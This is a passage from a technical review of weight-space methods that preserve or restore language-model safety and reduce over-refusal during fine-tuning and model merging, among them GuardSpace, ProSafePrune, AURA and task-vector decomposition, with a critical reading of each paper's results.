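If harmful requests produce the input (1, 0) and the task produces (0, 1), PδQ is ideal. If the inputs are swapped, output-side projection barely protects the task, because it reduces the shift by only 5%.

Q fully protects only inputs that lie entirely in the directions it removes. For the mixed input (0.6, 0.8), Pδ shifts the output by 1.48 and PδQ shifts it by 1.80. The shift is larger with Q because Q removes the response to (0, 1), which had partly offset the response to (1, 0).

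A developer could build Q for a real layer by recording the layer's inputs on ordinary prompts and removing their leading directions. But harmful and harmless requests share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so a Q that removes every direction ordinary prompts use might also stop the correction from responding to harmful ones. LSSF and Wei and colleagues' method of removing the utility directions both act only on the output side, so ordinary inputs can still activate the correction.

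### GuardSpace protects harmful prompts from fine-tuning

GuardSpace, the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, uses an input-side projector with the roles reversed. It protects the model's responses to harmful prompts from the fine-tuning update, so that no correction is needed afterwards. For each weight matrix W, it works as follows:

1. Run the aligned model on harmful prompts, record the layer's inputs as the columns of X, and compute C = XXᵀ.
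2. Find the eigenvectors of C with eigenvalue zero. They span the null space, the input directions that none of the recorded inputs uses. Let Q be the projector onto them, so that QX = 0.
3. Start the LoRA matrices B and A from the part of W that contributes least on harmful prompts, using the 128 smallest singular values of WC. Replace W with W′ = W − BAQ so that the model begins unchanged.
4. Train B and A on the new task, always using BAQ as the update.

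Whatever B and A learn,

(W′ + BAQ)X = W′X = WX,

and the layer's outputs on the recorded inputs stay the same. If every layer obeys this rule, each layer also passes unchanged inputs to the next, so the guarantee extends through the whole network. It covers only the recorded prompts, however. The method does not record the model's answers, so strictly speaking the guarantee ends with the first token of the answer.

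An exact null space may also not exist. The researchers build the projector from 520 prompts. Even at ten tokens per prompt, that gives 5,200 inputs, which will usually leave no direction unused in a layer with 4,096 input dimensions. The method therefore probably keeps directions whose eigenvalues are very small rather than zero (the paper's diagram labels them "≈ 0"), which makes the protection approximate.

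The approximation seems to work well. The table below shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 90% from GSM8K and 10% harmful. A classifier judged whether answers to harmful prompts were unsafe.

| Version | Unsafe answers | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 36.0% | 23.6% |
| GuardSpace, no projector | 52.0% | 28.6% |
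| GuardSpace, ordinary LoRA start | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projector provides nearly all of GuardSpace's safety. GuardSpace's starting point for training, which freezes the components that matter most on harmful prompts, did little for safety without the projector and mainly helped accuracy. On AG's News, using the starting point alone led to 58.8% unsafe answers, compared with 17.6% for plain LoRA. Wei and colleagues had also found that freezing safety-critical weights doesn't protect refusals. Frozen weights still compute what they did before, but the update can add anything to their output. The projector restricts which inputs the update can respond to.

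Building the projector from more prompts reduced unsafe answers up to a point, from 24.8% with 120 prompts to between 3.6% and 5.2% with 220 or more. Accuracy hardly changed, so protecting more inputs did not visibly limit learning. In another test, the researchers built the projector from hateful prompts about gender, race and religion and tested it on prompts about disability. Only 0.59% of answers were unsafe, the same as for the original model, compared with 34.41% for plain LoRA. Both sets of prompts come from one dataset, ToxiGen, so this is evidence that the protection extends to new targets of hate, but it doesn't test entirely different kinds of harm.

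GuardSpace also protected general ability. After fine-tuning on SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, MMLU accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 46.1% for the original model and 42.5% for plain LoRA. This may be because harmful prompts share many input directions with ordinary text, so shielding those directions also shields other abilities. If so, GuardSpace doesn't need a separate safety subspace.

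The researchers also tested a random projector as a control. Over ten passes through the training data, attack success stayed near zero with the null-space projector and near 100% with the random one. But restricting the update to random directions shouldn't be much worse than leaving it unrestricted, and training without any projector kept attack success low for about the first six passes. The random projector may have damaged the model in some other way, which makes the comparison less informative.

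GuardSpace has to be in place during training, so it can't repair a model that someone has already fine-tuned. The experiments also don't measure whether the model refuses harmless requests.

### Starting safety training from selected directions

Safety training itself can interfere with other abilities. Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, try to reduce this by choosing the directions in which a safety LoRA starts. They take the SVD of each original weight matrix W and give each output direction u the score

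uᵀΠˢu − uᵀΠᵘu.

Πˢ and Πᵘ are the ActSVD projectors for refusals and ordinary answers. The score is the share of u's squared length that lies in the refusal subspace minus the share that lies in the ordinary-answer subspace. It is high for directions that matter for refusals but not for ordinary answers, and near zero for directions important to both. For example, if the refusal subspace is the second coordinate axis and the ordinary-answer subspace is the first, u = (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

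The 128 highest-scoring directions and their matching input directions then initialize the LoRA, with singular values set to zero so that the model begins unchanged. Training can rotate these directions, as it did by more than 40 degrees in SAILS, so the updates are not constrained to safety-critical parameters, although Gu and colleagues describe them that way. The score depends only on the output directions. The input directions are included because the SVD pairs them with the output directions, so nothing stops the LoRA from responding to ordinary prompts.

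They applied the method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three kinds of safety training. CAT and ReFAT train the model against artificially disturbed internal representations, and CB controls how far its activations move from the original ones. Attack success in the table is an average over plain harmful requests and six jailbreak methods, with ten attempts per request. The 100 harmless requests come from XSTest and sound alarming. The general score averages the score on these requests with three ability tests.

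| Version | Attack success | General score | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.1% | 82.2 | 98% |
| ReFAT | 12.3% | 80.5 | 98% |
| ReFAT, selected directions | 9.7% | 82.2 | 98% |
| CAT | 19.1% | 56.6 | 70% |
| CAT, selected directions | 10.2% | 76.8 | 93% |
| CB | 2.6% | 78.7 | 84% |
| CB, selected directions | 2.5% | 82.1 | 96% |

Safety improved or held steady, and general scores rose in every case. For CB, nearly 90% of the increase in its general score came from answering more harmless requests. Its maths score barely changed, so the original CB training had mostly made the model refuse too much.

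The score-based selection explains only part of the benefit. When the researchers started CAT from randomly chosen singular vectors of W, the general score was 76.4, almost the same as with the selected ones. Starting from any of W's singular vectors seems to prevent most of the damage that CAT does with an ordinary LoRA. Selection mattered more for ReFAT, where random vectors gave 80.9. Selection may also have improved CAT's safety, since the random start had an attack success rate of 15.8%. But that row of results is identical, for all seven kinds of attack, to the row for the vectors with the largest singular values, so at least one of them is probably a copying error.

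### Training adapters to write in different directions

A developer who trains several LoRAs can also add a penalty for overlap. Das and Roy (2026), in *Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild*, propose AURA, a method for AI agents that switch between LoRAs as they move from one task to the next. The agent keeps a cache of activations from earlier steps, and Das and Roy suggest that leftovers from a maths problem, for example, disturb a later task. When training the k-th LoRA, BₖAₖ, AURA adds the penalty

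λ‖BₖᵀBⱼ‖²

for each earlier LoRA BⱼAⱼ, whose weights stay frozen. If the penalty reaches zero, the two updates write to perpendicular directions and their inner product is zero whatever their input matrices A contain. This protects the output directions of the earlier tasks in the same way as output-side projection, with training doing the work instead of a fixed projector.

In the main experiment, the models learned maths, then following instructions, then TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. AURA reduced the measured overlap between the maths and TruthfulQA adapters from about 1.29 to under 0.03. With the earlier tasks still in the cache, accuracy on TruthfulQA was 35.1% for ordinary LoRAs and 58.1% with AURA, compared with 58.4% with an empty cache. Applying the penalty only to attention gave 41.2%, so it had to cover all linear layers. A λ between 0.3 and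 0.8 worked well, but above 2 the model's retained maths performance fell from 99% to as low as 62%.

Das and Roy call the TruthfulQA stage safety alignment, but the test measures truthfulness, not refusals. A separate jailbreak test on a chain of five tasks is more relevant here, and AURA lowered attack success from about 55% to 25%. It is also unclear which ability AURA is supposed to protect. The abstract describes restricting reasoning updates so they don't affect safety, but safety comes last in the experiments, so the safety adapter has to avoid the directions that reasoning already uses.

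The penalty also doesn't block the route by which the interference is supposed to happen. If an earlier adapter has written Bⱼz into the activations and a later layer reads them directly, the new adapter responds with BₖAₖBⱼz. Preventing this requires AₖBⱼ = 0, a condition on what the new adapter reads, but AURA only compares the directions in which the two adapters write. The improvement may therefore have another cause. The penalty can even shrink without any change of direction, since halving Bₖ and doubling Aₖ leaves the update the same and cuts the penalty to a quarter. (The derivation assumes that the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors, but the training procedure doesn't enforce this.)

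### Refusing harmless requests

A safety correction interferes with an existing ability when it makes a model refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. The request produces inputs x similar to those of a harmful request, and the shift αPδx pushes the answer towards refusal. Projecting onto the directions used in refusals may leave this shift almost intact, because the projection keeps the components that produce refusal.

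Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProSafePrune*, reduce needless refusals by editing the weights of an aligned model. For each weight matrix in a few chosen layers, they record the outputs on three sets of prompts and use truncated SVD to build a projector for each set. P_harm comes from harmful requests, P_ord from ordinary ones and P_alarm from harmless requests that sound alarming. They then compute

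Ω = (I − P_ord) P_harm P_alarm

and replace W with (I − λΩ)W, where λ between 0 and 1 sets the strength. Reading the product from right to left, it keeps the part of the output that alarming but harmless requests use, narrows it to what harmful requests also use, and removes anything that ordinary requests need.

Suppose a layer has three output coordinates. Ordinary requests use the first, alarming but harmless ones use the first and second, and harmful ones use the second and third. With λ = 1, the edit deletes the second coordinate. Alarming but harmless requests then look like ordinary ones, while harmful requests can still be recognised by the third coordinate. Without P_alarm, the edit would also delete the third coordinate, so harmful requests could no longer be recognised.

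The results for Llama-2-7B are consistent with this explanation. The table shows how many harmless but alarming-sounding requests the model answered (OR-Bench and PHTest) and how many harmful requests it refused (AdvBench and JailbreakBench).

| Version | OR-Bench answered | PHTest answered | AdvBench refused | JailbreakBench refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.0% | 61.5% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
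| ProSafePrune | 73.0% | 94.5% | 98.5% | 94.0% |
| Without P_alarm | 90.5% | 96.5% | 79.5% | 71.0% |

The gain on OR-Bench may be somewhat overstated because Chen and colleagues also used OR-Bench prompts to build P_alarm, so PHTest is a more independent test. Llama-3-8B refused less to begin with, and the average share of harmless requests it answered across four lists rose from 73.3% to 86.8%. Its refusals on AdvBench fell from 99.0% to 96.5%.

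General scores rose slightly in most cases. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, rose from 49.0% to 53.0%. Chen and colleagues found that the original model assigned noticeable probability to refusal words even on these harmless questions, and that the edit reduced that probability. Some of what looks like lost ability after safety training may therefore be reluctance to answer.

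They also prove that the edit removes little energy. If Ω has rank r,

‖ΩW‖² / ‖W‖² ≤ r σ₁² / ‖W‖²,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of W. The right-hand side is small when W spreads its energy over many more than r directions. From this they conclude that the edit has little effect on the model's overall capability. The bound is correct, but their own results show why the conclusion doesn't follow. The same small change raised compliance on OR-Bench from 11% to 73%, so an edit with a small energy share can change behaviour a great deal. The evidence that it spares other abilities comes from the benchmark scores.

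ProSafePrune works on the output side, so it also changes the layer's response to harmful requests, which explains the small losses in safety. Chen and colleagues applied it to published chat models. It is not known whether it would remove needless refusals caused by a correction such as LSSF's.

### What discarding directions can cost

All of these methods discard something, and a projector that removes interference may also remove what the edit needs to work. Lei and colleagues argue that developers should choose which layers to edit and add the unfiltered task vector to those layers. Their evidence comes from the experiment on Gemma-3-4B-IT described earlier, which concerned mathematical ability, not safety.

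They made the task vector by training a rank-16 LoRA on 3,865 number theory problems. To choose layers, they took the ratio of each sparse autoencoder feature's response to number theory to its response to other subjects. A layer's score was the highest ratio among its 16,384 features, and they kept the 14 of 34 layers that scored at least 4. They added the vector to these layers, scaled by 0.8.

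Besides number theory, four other subjects improved significantly:

| Subject | Original | All 34 layers | Projected vector | Unfiltered, 14 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 29.6% | 30.0% | 33.9% | 39.4% |
| Counting and probability | 33.3% | 33.8% | 34.6% | 41.4% |
| Algebra | 61.3% | 58.1% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Geometry | 30.5% | 29.2% | 31.0% | 37.2% |
| Pre-algebra | 62.9% | 61.4% | 63.5% | 69.6% |

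Intermediate algebra rose from 16.6% to 19.6%, which was not significant, and precalculus stayed at 20.5%. Adding the vector to every layer lowered three of the scores in the table, so restricting an edit to some layers can limit interference without projection. Safe LoRA's results also suggested this.

The gain in number theory was significant at any scaling factor from 0.7 to 1.1, but the results are more sensitive to the choice of layers. Raising the threshold from 4 to 4.5 left 11 layers, and none of the seven subjects improved significantly. A different set of 11 layers, made by dropping the three deepest of the original 14, improved six subjects. An adjacent block of layers in the middle of the network, chosen without the autoencoder, improved three. The scores seem to help, but a developer would have to test the threshold for each model. Lei and colleagues tried more than 30 configurations,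 which raises the odds that one succeeded by chance. The gain in number theory remains significant, however, even after multiplying the main p-value of 0.0007 by 30 to allow for this.

The evidence against projection is weaker than the evidence for choosing layers. Lei and colleagues attribute the projected vector's failure to a mismatch between directions in activation space and changes in the weights. But the best projected edit was also more than 50 times smaller than the unfiltered edit in the same layers, because it kept about 2.1% of the vector's norm and used a scaling factor of 0.7. An edit that small would probably do little in any direction. A fair test would scale up the projected vector until both edits were the same size.

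The small number of directions may explain the loss. Lei and colleagues label this version "rank-3". If that means three directions per layer, an output-side projection onto three random directions would keep about 3.4% of the norm in a model with 2,560-dimensional activations, which is close to what their projections kept. LSSF's projectors keep many more directions, so this failure is weak evidence about how they perform. Still, the study is a reason to report how much of a safety vector survives projection and to compare the projected vector with the unfiltered one in the same layers.

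Choosing layers didn't prevent interference between two task vectors. When Lei and colleagues added a second vector, for counting and probability, and applied both at full strength, algebra accuracy was about 50%, compared with 61.3% for the original model.

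## Separating the shared and unique parts of several task vectors

A developer with several task vectors for the same model can compare their subspaces. A direction that appears in the vectors for toxicity, physics and medicine is unlikely to be specific to toxicity, and the developer can keep, scale or remove that shared part separately. Most methods for this come from model merging, which adds the task vectors of several fine-tuned models to get one model that can do all their tasks. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on image classifiers, so there is less evidence about how well they work on language models.

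### Finding the shared directions

Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, split each task vector into a shared part and a unique part. For each weight matrix, they proceed as follows:

1. Compute the SVD of each vector's weight change Δᵢ and build the projector Pᵢ = UᵢUᵢᵀ from its output directions.
2. Multiply the projectors to get P₁P₂…Pₖ.
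3. Find the eigenvectors of this product, the directions that it only rescales, and keep those with a scale factor (eigenvalue) above 0.85. The projectors leave these directions nearly unchanged, so every vector writes to them or to something close.
4. Build a projector P_shared from the directions kept. The shared part of each vector is P_sharedΔᵢ, and the unique part is Δᵢ − P_sharedΔᵢ.

For two task vectors, each eigenvalue is the squared cosine of an angle between their subspaces, so a threshold of 0.85 counts directions as shared when the angle is at most about 23 degrees. Suppose a layer has three outputs and the toxicity vector has rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so it changes only the first two outputs. A second vector changes the outputs only along (0.96, 0, 0.28). The product of their projectors has the eigenvalue 0.96² ≈ 0.92, and its eigenvector is the first output axis. The shared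 part of the toxicity vector is therefore its first row, and the unique part is its second. If the second vector changed the outputs along (0.8, 0, 0.6) instead, the eigenvalue would be 0.64, and the whole toxicity vector would count as unique.

The method ignores singular values, so a direction that contributes little to a task vector counts as much as its strongest one. As in Safe LoRA's exact formula, if the weight changes were square and full rank, every projector would be the identity, so every direction would count as shared, leaving no unique part. Damirchi's group does not describe a truncation step, but their edits did change the models, so something in the computation presumably limited the ranks.

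The meaning of "shared" also depends on how one combines the vectors. A product of ten projectors keeps only the directions common to all ten vectors. For toxicity, Damirchi and colleagues applied the procedure iteratively, which seems to mean they removed the toxicity vector's overlap with the other vectors one at a time. What remains is then unique in a stricter sense, because no other vector in the collection shares it.

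### Subtracting only the unique part of a toxicity vector

The language-model experiment used the base version of Llama-2-7B. Damirchi and colleagues made two toxicity vectors by fine-tuning it with a rank-256 variant of LoRA on toxic text from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts from the web. They computed comparison vectors from other fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B that they downloaded, including models for physics problems, clinical notes and questions about the Roman Empire. They then subtracted the unique part of each toxicity vector from the base model.

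The table shows toxicity on both datasets and the average score on four control tasks (GSM8K, BBH, MMLU and the multilingual question-answering benchmark TyDiQA). Model Surgery, an earlier method, trains a classifier on the model's activations to find the weight rows linked to toxicity, then edits those rows.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Control average |
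|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |

The last column has two values for the unique part because each toxicity vector produces a separate edited model. The paper's headline figure, a 47% reduction in toxicity, is a drop of 47 percentage points on ToxiGen, or 59% of the original score.

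Subtracting the unique parts slightly reduced general knowledge, lowering MMLU accuracy from 41.7 to 39.5 in one edited model and 39.7 in the other. Subtracting the whole vector lowered it to 37.8. The difference was larger on BBH, where the whole vector lowered the score from 39.0 to 30.1 and the unique parts lowered it to 37.8 and 36.3.

Differences in subtraction strength probably don't explain the advantage over the whole vector. Subtracting less of the whole vector would have left even more toxicity, and subtracting more would probably have further hurt performance on the control tasks, where it already did worse. Still, the researchers did not test removing an equal number of random directions from the toxicity vector, so it's unclear how much of the advantage depended on choosing the shared ones.

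With more comparison vectors in the collection, control scores fell more slowly as the multiplier on the subtracted unique part increased. The paper concludes that a larger collection isolates toxicity better. However, a larger collection also removes more of the toxicity vector, so the same multiplier gives a smaller edit, and some of the slower decline would happen even if isolation did not improve.

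Damirchi and colleagues describe the comparison models as unrelated to toxic text. They mention seven in the main text but list ten in the appendix, including Meta's safety-trained Llama-2 chat model. If that model was in the collection, the edit avoided the output directions that toxic fine-tuning shared with Meta's alignment update, and toxicity still fell sharply. This would suggest that one can make a model less toxic without editing along those shared directions. It provides little evidence about refusals, since the base model had not learned to refuse and the test measured only how toxic its text was.

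For image classification, the shared parts were more useful than the unique parts because the aim here was to transfer knowledge to a new task. For each of ten datasets, the researchers left out that dataset's vector and tuned the strengths of the remaining vectors on it. Average accuracy was 61.5% with shared parts, 58.3% with whole vectors and 55.3% with unique parts.

### Measuring interference between singular vectors

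Instead of sorting directions into shared and unique, one can measure how strongly two vectors interact and adjust them. Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2024), in *Task Singular Vectors*, place the output directions of all tasks side by side in a matrix U, the input directions in V, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. They define singular task interference as

STI = ‖(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)‖₁.

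The singular vectors within one task are perpendicular to each other, so the only nonzero entries in UᵀU − I and VᵀV − I come from overlaps between different tasks.

For two rank-one changes σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ and σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ, let a be the cosine between u₁ and u₂ and b the cosine between v₁ and v₂. Taking the norm as the sum of absolute entries gives

STI = |ab|(σ₁ + σ₂).

The score is therefore zero if the changes are orthogonal on either the input or the output side. The inner product of the two matrices, σ₁σ₂ab, is also zero then, but unlike STI, it can be negative. The table shows three cases with singular values of 1 and a common input direction v.

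| Output directions | Sum of the changes | Inner product | STI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | u₁vᵀ + u₂vᵀ | 0 | 0 |
| Aligned (u₂ = u₁) | 2u₁vᵀ | 1 | 2 |
| Opposed (u₂ = −u₁) | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Aligned changes double each other's effect and opposed changes cancel, yet both get the same STI. (Reversing both u and v would leave the change as it was, so opposition requires a reversal on only one side.)

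The merging method TSV-Merge reduces this interference in two steps. With T tasks, it keeps the top 1/T of each task vector's singular components. It then replaces U and V with the closest matrices whose columns are all perpendicular unit vectors. For example, the output directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are 53 degrees apart. The method turns each outward by 18 degrees, to (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), which makes both tasks' directions somewhat less accurate.

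The main results are on image classifiers based on CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. When Gargiulo and colleagues merged eight tasks into the smallest model, average accuracy was 85.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary task arithmetic. They also tested the two steps separately, measuring accuracy relative to the individual fine-tuned models. Task arithmetic scored 76.5%, truncation alone 75.2%, orthogonal directions alone 82.6%, and both together 92.3%. Truncation helped only when the directions were also made orthogonal. Keeping a few directions per vector doesn't by itself prevent interference, because the directions kept from different vectors may coincide.

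### The largest components can do the most harm

Keeping the top r components of a task vector suits that vector's own task but can harm others. *AdaRank* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by merging the vectors of all image tasks except one, then adding single components of the missing vector and measuring the change in every task's loss, the error that training minimises. The top components reduced the loss on their own task the most, but they often raised the other tasks' losses by more. Components from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, helped with recognising house numbers but hurt the classification of textures.

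AdaRank therefore learns which components to keep. It gives each component a switch and sets the switches to minimise the entropy of the merged model's predictions on unlabelled test data, which favours confident predictions. It often switched off top components and kept some of the weakest ones. On eight image tasks, keeping a fixed top 16% of each vector's components gave 68.8% accuracy. Choosing among that 16% raised accuracy to 87.5%, and choosing among all components gave 87.9%. Part of this gain came from also learning the strength of each vector in each layer. With ordinary task arithmetic, learning only the strengths gave 80.1%, learning only the switches gave 79.9%, and learning both gave 87.9%.

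Lee and colleagues also merged language models, though small ones fine-tuned for seven text classification tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Method | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned models | 84.8 | 76.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 67.2 | 60.6 |
| Task arithmetic, learned strengths | 67.6 | 60.0 |
| Task arithmetic, AdaRank | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| TSV-Merge | 66.9 | 62.0 |
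| TSV-Merge, learned strengths | 70.7 | 62.2 |
| TSV-Merge, AdaRank | 73.1 | 67.4 |

Choosing components improved results by 2 to 5 points over learned strengths in all four comparisons. TSV-Merge's large advantage over task arithmetic on images nearly disappeared.

These results suggest that keeping the top r directions, as LSSF does, is not always the best choice. Testing LSSF's directions one at a time on both harmful and ordinary requests would show which ones weaken the model's other abilities. AdaRank's objective would not work for safety, because a model that confidently answers harmful requests also has low entropy.

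### Common and unique directions in language models

The broadest test on current language models comes from Wang, Zou and Li (2026), in *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging*. Their method, CUSD, works on the input side. For each weight matrix, it finds one set of perpendicular input directions for all the task vectors and measures how strongly each vector responds to each direction v, using the length ‖Δᵢv‖. Directions with similar responses across tasks count as common, and those that one or a few tasks dominate count as unique. The cutoff comes from a dip in the distribution of the differences between tasks. With Cᵢ and Rᵢ for the common and unique parts of vector i, the merged vector is

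F(C₁, …, Cₖ) + β(R₁ + … + Rₖ),

where F is any existing merging method and β sets how much of the unique parts to keep.

A direction counts as "common" here if the task vectors map it to outputs of about equal length, even if those outputs are opposite. For example, if one task vector maps the input v to (1, 0) and another maps it to (−1, 0), v counts as common, but simply adding the two vectors cancels these outputs.

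Wang and colleagues merged models that specialised in code, mathematics and multilingual tasks, using four Llama models with 3 or 8 billion weights and two Gemma models with 2 or 9 billion. They tested CUSD with four merging methods, and it improved 22 of the 24 combinations of model and method, left one unchanged and slightly worsened one. The gains were modest. On the 8-billion-weight Llama Instruct model, for example, CUSD raised task arithmetic from 82.5% to 86.5% of the individual models' performance. The largest gain on these models was 4.3 points, compared with 22.5 on RoBERTa-large, an older text model.

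The language models also needed more of their unique parts. Image classifiers did best with β near zero, while the Llama and Gemma models did best with β between about 0.2 and 0.5. In the image classifiers and RoBERTa, fewer than 1% of directions were unique. The larger language models had far more unique directions, which held between 17% and 81% of the updates' total size by the paper's measure, so discarding them would have removed much of what the models had learned.

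On one image classifier, CUSD reached 76.5% accuracy. Treating the same number of randomly chosen directions as unique gave 59.2%, and choosing the directions with the most energy gave 73.8%. The choice of directions clearly mattered, but weakening the strongest ones gave most of the benefit, even without any comparison of how evenly the tasks used them.

### Removing what other tasks use

Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, takes a stricter approach. For each weight matrix, JNSP finds the 16 input directions to which each task's update responds most strongly. It then removes from every task vector whatever responds to the other tasks' directions:

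Δ̃ᵢ = Δᵢ(I − Qᵢ),

where Qᵢ projects onto the combined top directions of all tasks except i. The merged model adds up the results. If two tasks share a top direction, both lose their response to it, and the merged model may have none left.

JNSP worked well on eight image tasks, averaging 89.5% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for task arithmetic. It failed on RoBERTa-large, where it scored 31.4 after merging eight models for language-understanding tasks, while task arithmetic scored 59.7. Some of the gap comes from scaling, because JNSP adds its vectors at full strength and task arithmetic used a factor of 0.2. At full strength, task arithmetic scored only 39.8, still about 8 points higher than JNSP.

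The language vectors had an average overlap of 0.142, compared with 0.179 for the image vectors, and both values were far above chance. So the amount of overlap didn't predict whether removing it would help. Xia suggests that the removed directions may carry structure that every language task needs, but did not test this. A variant that kept the part common to all tasks and projected only the remainder scored 69.5, which fits the idea. Xia did not test models that generate text, so it is unknown whether JNSP would fail on them too.

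### Shared directions in safety repair

In the toxicity experiment, subtracting the shared directions damaged general ability, so the edit should exclude them. But a single safety repair for many fine-tuned models, such as LSSF's, needs to keep the directions those models share, because it can cancel only the drift they have in common.

The two uses of "shared" involve different collections of vectors. Damirchi and colleagues compared an unwanted behaviour with useful skills, so overlap meant that removing the behaviour could also damage those skills. A repair calls for comparing several estimates of the same safety change, such as safety vectors made from different harmful datasets. Directions that appear in all of these vectors are less likely to reflect the topics or style of one dataset.

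A developer could use both comparisons. Let P_s project onto the directions that several safety vectors share, and P_o onto the leading directions of ordinary task vectors. The correction would then be a multiple of

(I − P_o)P_sδ,

which keeps what the safety vectors have in common and removes what ordinary skills also use. This has the same form as the matrix that Wei and colleagues used to isolate refusals, with directions from weight changes in place of directions from activations. None of the merging papers tests it on refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues' results suggest a difficulty, since harmful and mathematical updates overlapped strongly in their models, and removing the overlap might leave too little of the safety vector to restore refusals.

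Methods for reducing interference also need care when one of the vectors is a correction. Opposed changes are a problem in model merging because one task erases another, but a safety vector is supposed to oppose the drift. A perfect correction at equal strength would get the same STI as two identical updates. If TSV-Merge were used to combine a fine-tuning update with a safety vector, it would turn opposed directions until they were perpendicular, and the correction would no longer cancel the drift.
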